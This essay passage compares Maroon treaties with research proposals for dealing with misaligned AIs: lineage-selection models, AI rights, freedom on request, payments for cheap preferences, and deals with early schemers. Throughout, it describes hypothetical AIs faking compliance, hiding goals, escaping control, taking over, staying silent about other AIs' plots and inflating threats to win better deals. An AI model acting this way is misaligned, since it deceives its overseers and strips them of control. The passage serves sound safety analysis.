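Lo and Zhao ask a similar question without assuming that AIs bargain or plan. In their November 2026 model, AIs are a population in which some kinds of behavior spread faster than others. A lineage is a group of AI copies that share weights and infrastructure. Each copy either spends some of its resources on a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao count as aligned behavior, or spends them all on making more copies.

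Helping humans slows the growth of a lineage of AI copies, but it can work as insurance. Occasionally a failure hits every copy at once, and people help some of them recover. If people favor the copies that have been useful to them, a lineage that sometimes helps can outgrow one that never does.

Suppose that each generation of AIs has a 2 percent chance of such a failure, that helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources, and that people give no other rewards. Natural selection will favor helpful behavior at most 20 percent of the time, which is the chance of failure divided by the share of resources used. Reaching that maximum requires people to judge perfectly which copies have helped, and AIs to have no means of repairing themselves. Helping disappears if people judge correctly less than about 86 percent of the time. It also disappears once AIs can repair themselves about a fifth as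 well as people can, however good human judgment is.

Dependence on humans can therefore weaken long before the AIs are fully independent. A lineage may put resources into repairing itself, or its population may grow until there is too little human help per AI to matter. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and they benefit even if only others do it.

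Some helpful behavior may survive but not be enough for humans. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AIs become more numerous. When AIs can grow without people, either growth or decline in the human population can reinforce itself, because the more people there are to help with repairs, the more worthwhile it is for AIs to be useful.

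Luck can decide the outcome. In 52 percent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth. In one run, five early failures slowed the AIs long enough for the human population to grow and for helpful behavior to spread. In another, with only one early failure, the human population fell toward zero. The 52 percent is not an estimate of humanity's chances, because nobody knows the real values of the quantities in the model.

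If AIs cannot repair themselves at all, they cannot drive the human population to zero in this model. As people become scarce, each new failure destroys more of the AIs, and the human population can recover. The Maroons needed plantations to raid and trade with, so they had a similar reason not to want every planter gone. But the AIs' dependence protects humans only from extinction, and human numbers could still fall a long way before recovering.

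Lo and Zhao also consider what happens while people can restrict which AIs multiply. In one example, people misjudge 10 percent of AIs, and real compliance spreads only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an offender's copies. AIs do better by ignoring human wishes if the penalty is weaker. If it is stronger, faking compliance works better, because an AI that really complies still risks being punished by mistake. Escaping human control can also become more attractive than complying.

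Good behavior that people enforced may fade after they lose control. Suppose helping people uses 5 percent of an AI's resources, people no longer reward it, and 50 generations of AIs pass in one human generation. Lineages that always help will shrink to about 8 percent of their original size relative to lineages that never help. An AI that behaved well under supervision could therefore have descendants that ignore people, even if it never deceived anyone.

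## What terms of coexistence with AIs have been proposed?

Cudjoe's 1739 treaty set out what each side would get and owe. It relied on colonial courts and on each side's ability to fight, and it did nothing for most of the people still enslaved. Researchers have proposed several ways of living with AIs that have their own goals, and each leaves open similar questions about terms, enforcement and who is left out. Applying the treaty's history to these proposals is an inference, because the treaty was between human beings.

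### A territory for AIs

Goldstein suggests that humans could voluntarily create a physical state for AIs, for example in Antarctica. Its main purpose would be to create a border. If the two sides went to war, they could fight over where the border ran instead of trying to destroy each other. The border would be a focal point, like the shoreline in one of Schelling's examples, where an army that crosses the water has plainly broken any unspoken agreement to stay on its own side.

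Distance would also make it easier for the two sides to leave each other alone, because armies usually get weaker the farther they operate from home. AIs don't have that distance from humans while their computers are in human cities. Goldstein also mentions a cruder way to limit a war, taken from the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 writing on disarmament. Humans would publish a "price list" of what the AIs would lose for each attack, pairing each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

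The treaty of 1739 set territorial limits that both sides could check, such as where Cudjoe's people could live and hunt. A border would be less useful for checking on AIs, because an AI could keep its computers in Antarctica and secretly run copies of itself elsewhere, so humans would still have to search their own data centers.

Antarctica has no Indigenous population to displace, unlike most land that settlers have called empty. But seven countries claim parts of it, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty sets those claims aside and bans military bases. Many governments would therefore have to agree to let AIs settle there. The AIs would also have to import nearly everything at first.

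Goldstein points out that territory can itself shift power, and an AI state's territory could either weaken or strengthen it. AIs gathered in one place would at first be easier to attack than scattered copies, just as Gana Zumba's followers were more exposed after they left their hills for Cucaú. But once the AIs had their own power stations and chip factories, humans could no longer shut them down by cutting off supplies. Humans who expected this would have a reason to attack before the factories were finished.

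### Contracts, property and courts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. They describe the resulting situation as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack, permanently disempowering the other, or ignore the other and pursue their own goals.

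| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that the real situation might be a different game. They use this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

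A promise not to delete AIs would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose humans made AIs work for them but treated them well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to humans. The AIs would obey, since rebelling would bring them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also always be tempted to break the promise, because they would lose whatever it gave the AIs.

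Trade is easier to sustain because both sides gain from it. For instance, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm). Without property rights, an AI's owner could take whatever the AI earned, and without tort rights, people could force it to accept bad terms by threatening to destroy it.

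A contract between humans and AIs never to go to war would be worthless, because the winner might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, and the two sides can keep making new ones. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than the 5,000 gained from a successful attack.

This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only for very patient parties. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trade would then have to be more valuable or more frequent to keep the peace.

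Trust also matters, because each side will still attack if it expects the other to. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only for a side that puts the chance of being attacked below 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help build this trust by showing them that humans intend to trade.

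People must also have something to sell to AIs. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires a slower accountant for $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason. But if it were short of energy, which people need to live, it would do better to take the energy. Mohseni's model has a similar limit, since an AI that no longer needs people has little reason to pay them.

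Salib and Goldstein do not think rights would restrain the most capable AIs. An AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses, and had nothing to gain from trade, would attack anyway. Rights could even increase the danger if a weaker AI used its earnings to become that powerful. They would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to disclose how they used computing power. They would also deny AIs any right to reproduce and any broad right to privacy. The threat of losing its property could deter an AI from breaking these rules, but would not deter one that already expects to be deleted.

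Cudjoe's treaty also tied rights to duties, but the governor and the Assembly could decide on their own that the Maroons had broken an agreement, as they did with Trelawny Town in 1796.

AI rights would have the same weakness. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to override those rights if AIs did something terrifying, and they offer this as reassurance for anyone who worries about granting rights too early. This would protect humans, but it would also give AIs a reason to doubt that their rights would last. AIs could rely on their rights more if an independent court had to find a breach before people could override them.

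### Freedom on request

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that humans should strongly consider granting legal freedoms, including self-ownership, to AIs that ask for them. An AI that expects its developers to modify or delete it if they discover its goals has good reason to hide those goals. Humans would then have to keep outwitting AIs that were getting better at deception. An AI that could pursue its goals legally would have less reason to hide them.

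Barnett would keep some controls and would not grant every right an AI requested. He also thinks people would lose little from the policy if AIs turned out to share human goals, because the AIs could give their income to people.

Steven Byrnes compares this reasoning to handing money to burglars so that they no longer have to pick locks. He argues that wherever the law draws the line, an AI that wants something the law forbids will look for a way to get it. Barnett still expects most AIs to do better by obeying a well-designed law, except those that want to steal for its own sake.

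Barnett is right that rights can give an AI a reason to obey the law, since an AI with no property could not lose any, however likely it was to be caught. But humans would still need to catch a large share of offenders. In Byrnes's example, an AI that secretly starts a pandemic expects to double its wealth and has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, it can expect to end up with 1.2 times its present wealth, so it does better by breaking the law. Obeying becomes the better choice once the chance of getting caught exceeds 50 percent.

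Granting freedom on request would also give every AI a reason to ask for it. Critics of the Palmares agreement had a similar fear, that it would encourage more people to run away. To avoid losing their most valuable systems, AI developers could train them never to ask, which would bring back the concealment that Barnett hopes to end.

The war of 1795 is a better argument for his approach, because the governor could have tested Trelawny Town's intentions by granting some of its modest demands. Humans could test an AI the same way if they started with freedoms they could safely take back.

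### Paying for limited wishes

Some of what an AI wants may be very easy for its developers to provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends granting such wishes as long as nobody catches the AI undermining human control. For example, if an AI wants a high score on every task, developers could give it one without changing the version of the AI that people use.

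A similar wish can be hard or risky to satisfy if the AI has a different reason for it. For example, an AI might want high scores because they would give it power over the long term. It is also hard or risky for developers to satisfy an AI that wants to disable their monitoring, shape the weights they deploy, or affect distant events that they don't control.

To decide how much to offer the AI, developers would give it a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the reward until the AI had no strong preference. An AI whose wishes were all cheap to satisfy would then have little reason to rebel unless its chance of success exceeded 99 percent of its confidence that the developers would deliver the reward. If it were 80 percent confident, its chance of success would have to exceed about 79 percent.

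Redwood Research compares these wishes to hunger, which is harmless in people who can get food honestly. But a government's well-fed opponents have more time to organize a revolt. Likewise, an AI might focus more on seeking power once it has been granted the wishes that take little to satisfy, although it would still want to avoid losing its rewards. It might also work less hard.

The method depends on finding out what an AI wants, which may be the hardest part. The essay describes trying a version of it on Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The model may have had none or may not have revealed them. The promised $55 still went to charity, a small example of how developers might build a record of keeping their word.

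These payments would give an AI no autonomy. They resemble the goods that the Dutch delivered to Suriname's Maroons, but the Maroons also got self-government.

An AI with an unlimited goal would demand far more than one with a limited goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, values each additional one equally, and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. Humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from rebelling. Even if its chance were only 2 percent, it would want more than 2 percent of those resources. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips would need just a tiny share, so it would accept an offer of that share if it thought humans were more likely to deliver it than a takeover was to succeed.

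Cudjoe's requests were limited in that the colony could give his people freedom and a place to live and trade without giving up its plantations.

### Deals with early misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes compensating AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In return, such an AI would reveal its misalignment and help prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous AIs. A comment on the proposal adds that AIs with limited wants could be bought off with a tiny share of all future resources.

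The offer has to come early because, according to *Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a short summary by one of the proposal's authors, AIs strong enough to take over probably won't want such a deal, while weaker ones may have no better option. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what a deal would look like in practice.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes one possible deal, in which AIs would promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay them after verifying that the AIs had kept the promise and would spend the money acceptably. This protects humans, but the AIs would have to do their part first and trust humans to judge it fairly.

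An AI might also suspect that the offer was an experiment. *Being honest with AIs* points out that the AI could give up evidence of its misalignment and never receive the promised payment. Redwood Research notes that humans would have to offer more generous terms to make up for this doubt. In the paperclip example, an AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over and 80 percent confidence that it would be paid would want more than 62.5 percent of all resources.

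The strength of a promise also depends on who makes it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, safety researchers or private funders could start without much political support, and sooner than the law could be changed. But General Walpole made his promise in good faith, and the governor and Assembly of Jamaica overrode him. A researcher's promise to an AI would be similarly weak if the company or the government could cancel it.

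| Arrangement | What the weaker side gets | What it owes | Who enforces the terms | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cudjoe's treaty | Freedom, land and limited self-rule | Peace, military help and the return of runaways | Colonial courts, and each side's ability to fight | People still enslaved |
| AI territory | Land and self-rule | Respect for the border | Each side's ability to fight | AIs that run elsewhere |
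| Private legal rights | Contracts, property and tort claims | Obedience to the law, disclosure and limits on growth | Human courts and regulators | Unauthorized copies, and workers whom AIs undercut |
| Freedom on request | Self-ownership and other legal freedoms | Obedience to the law | Human courts | AIs whose training keeps them from asking |
| Cheap payments | Rewards, but no autonomy | No attempts to undermine control | The developer | AIs with open-ended goals |
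| Early deals | A later payment | Disclosure, and help against other AIs | Whoever made the promise | Later AIs, and people who had no say in the deal |

### Should AIs police other AIs?

An early AI that helped humans against later AIs would resemble the Maroons who returned runaways and fought rebels for the colony. Those Maroons knew the mountains better than the colony's soldiers did, and an AI might likewise recognize another AI's deception sooner than a person would. The early AI might also have its own reasons to help, because a later AI with different goals could take over and leave it with nothing.

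The arrangement could make it harder for AIs to unite against humans. Redwood Research argues that AIs would be harder for an adversary to win over if their easily satisfied wishes had already been met. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they struggle to coordinate. Jamaica's colonists benefited from similar divisions among the Maroon towns in 1795.

But an AI could be paid for information that humans can't easily check. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog warns that an early AI might exaggerate the danger from its successor to get a better deal. Humans might then pay too much, or halt useful research for no reason. Bryan Edwards told a similar story about Maroons who claimed rewards for rebels they had not killed. Humans could pay only for reports they confirmed independently, but then they would learn less about the threats they understood least.

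An AI might also do better by staying silent about another AI's plot. Suppose that humans would pay it 10 for reporting the plot, which has a 20 percent chance of success, and that it would get nothing if it stayed silent and the plot failed. It would then gain more on average by staying silent if its share of a successful takeover was worth more than 50. A copy with the same goals might not need to promise it a share, because the takeover itself would advance those goals. Another comment on Redwood Research's blog raises the broader possibility that an AI might expect other misaligned AIs to arrive at values like its own after reflection. The Ndyuka similarly kept up secret dealings with other Maroon groups despite their treaty.

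The payment would also have to remain worth having after the threat had passed. An AI that expected humans to stop paying once its rivals were gone would have a reason to leave some rivals in place, just as Jamaica's Maroons had a reason not to catch every runaway.
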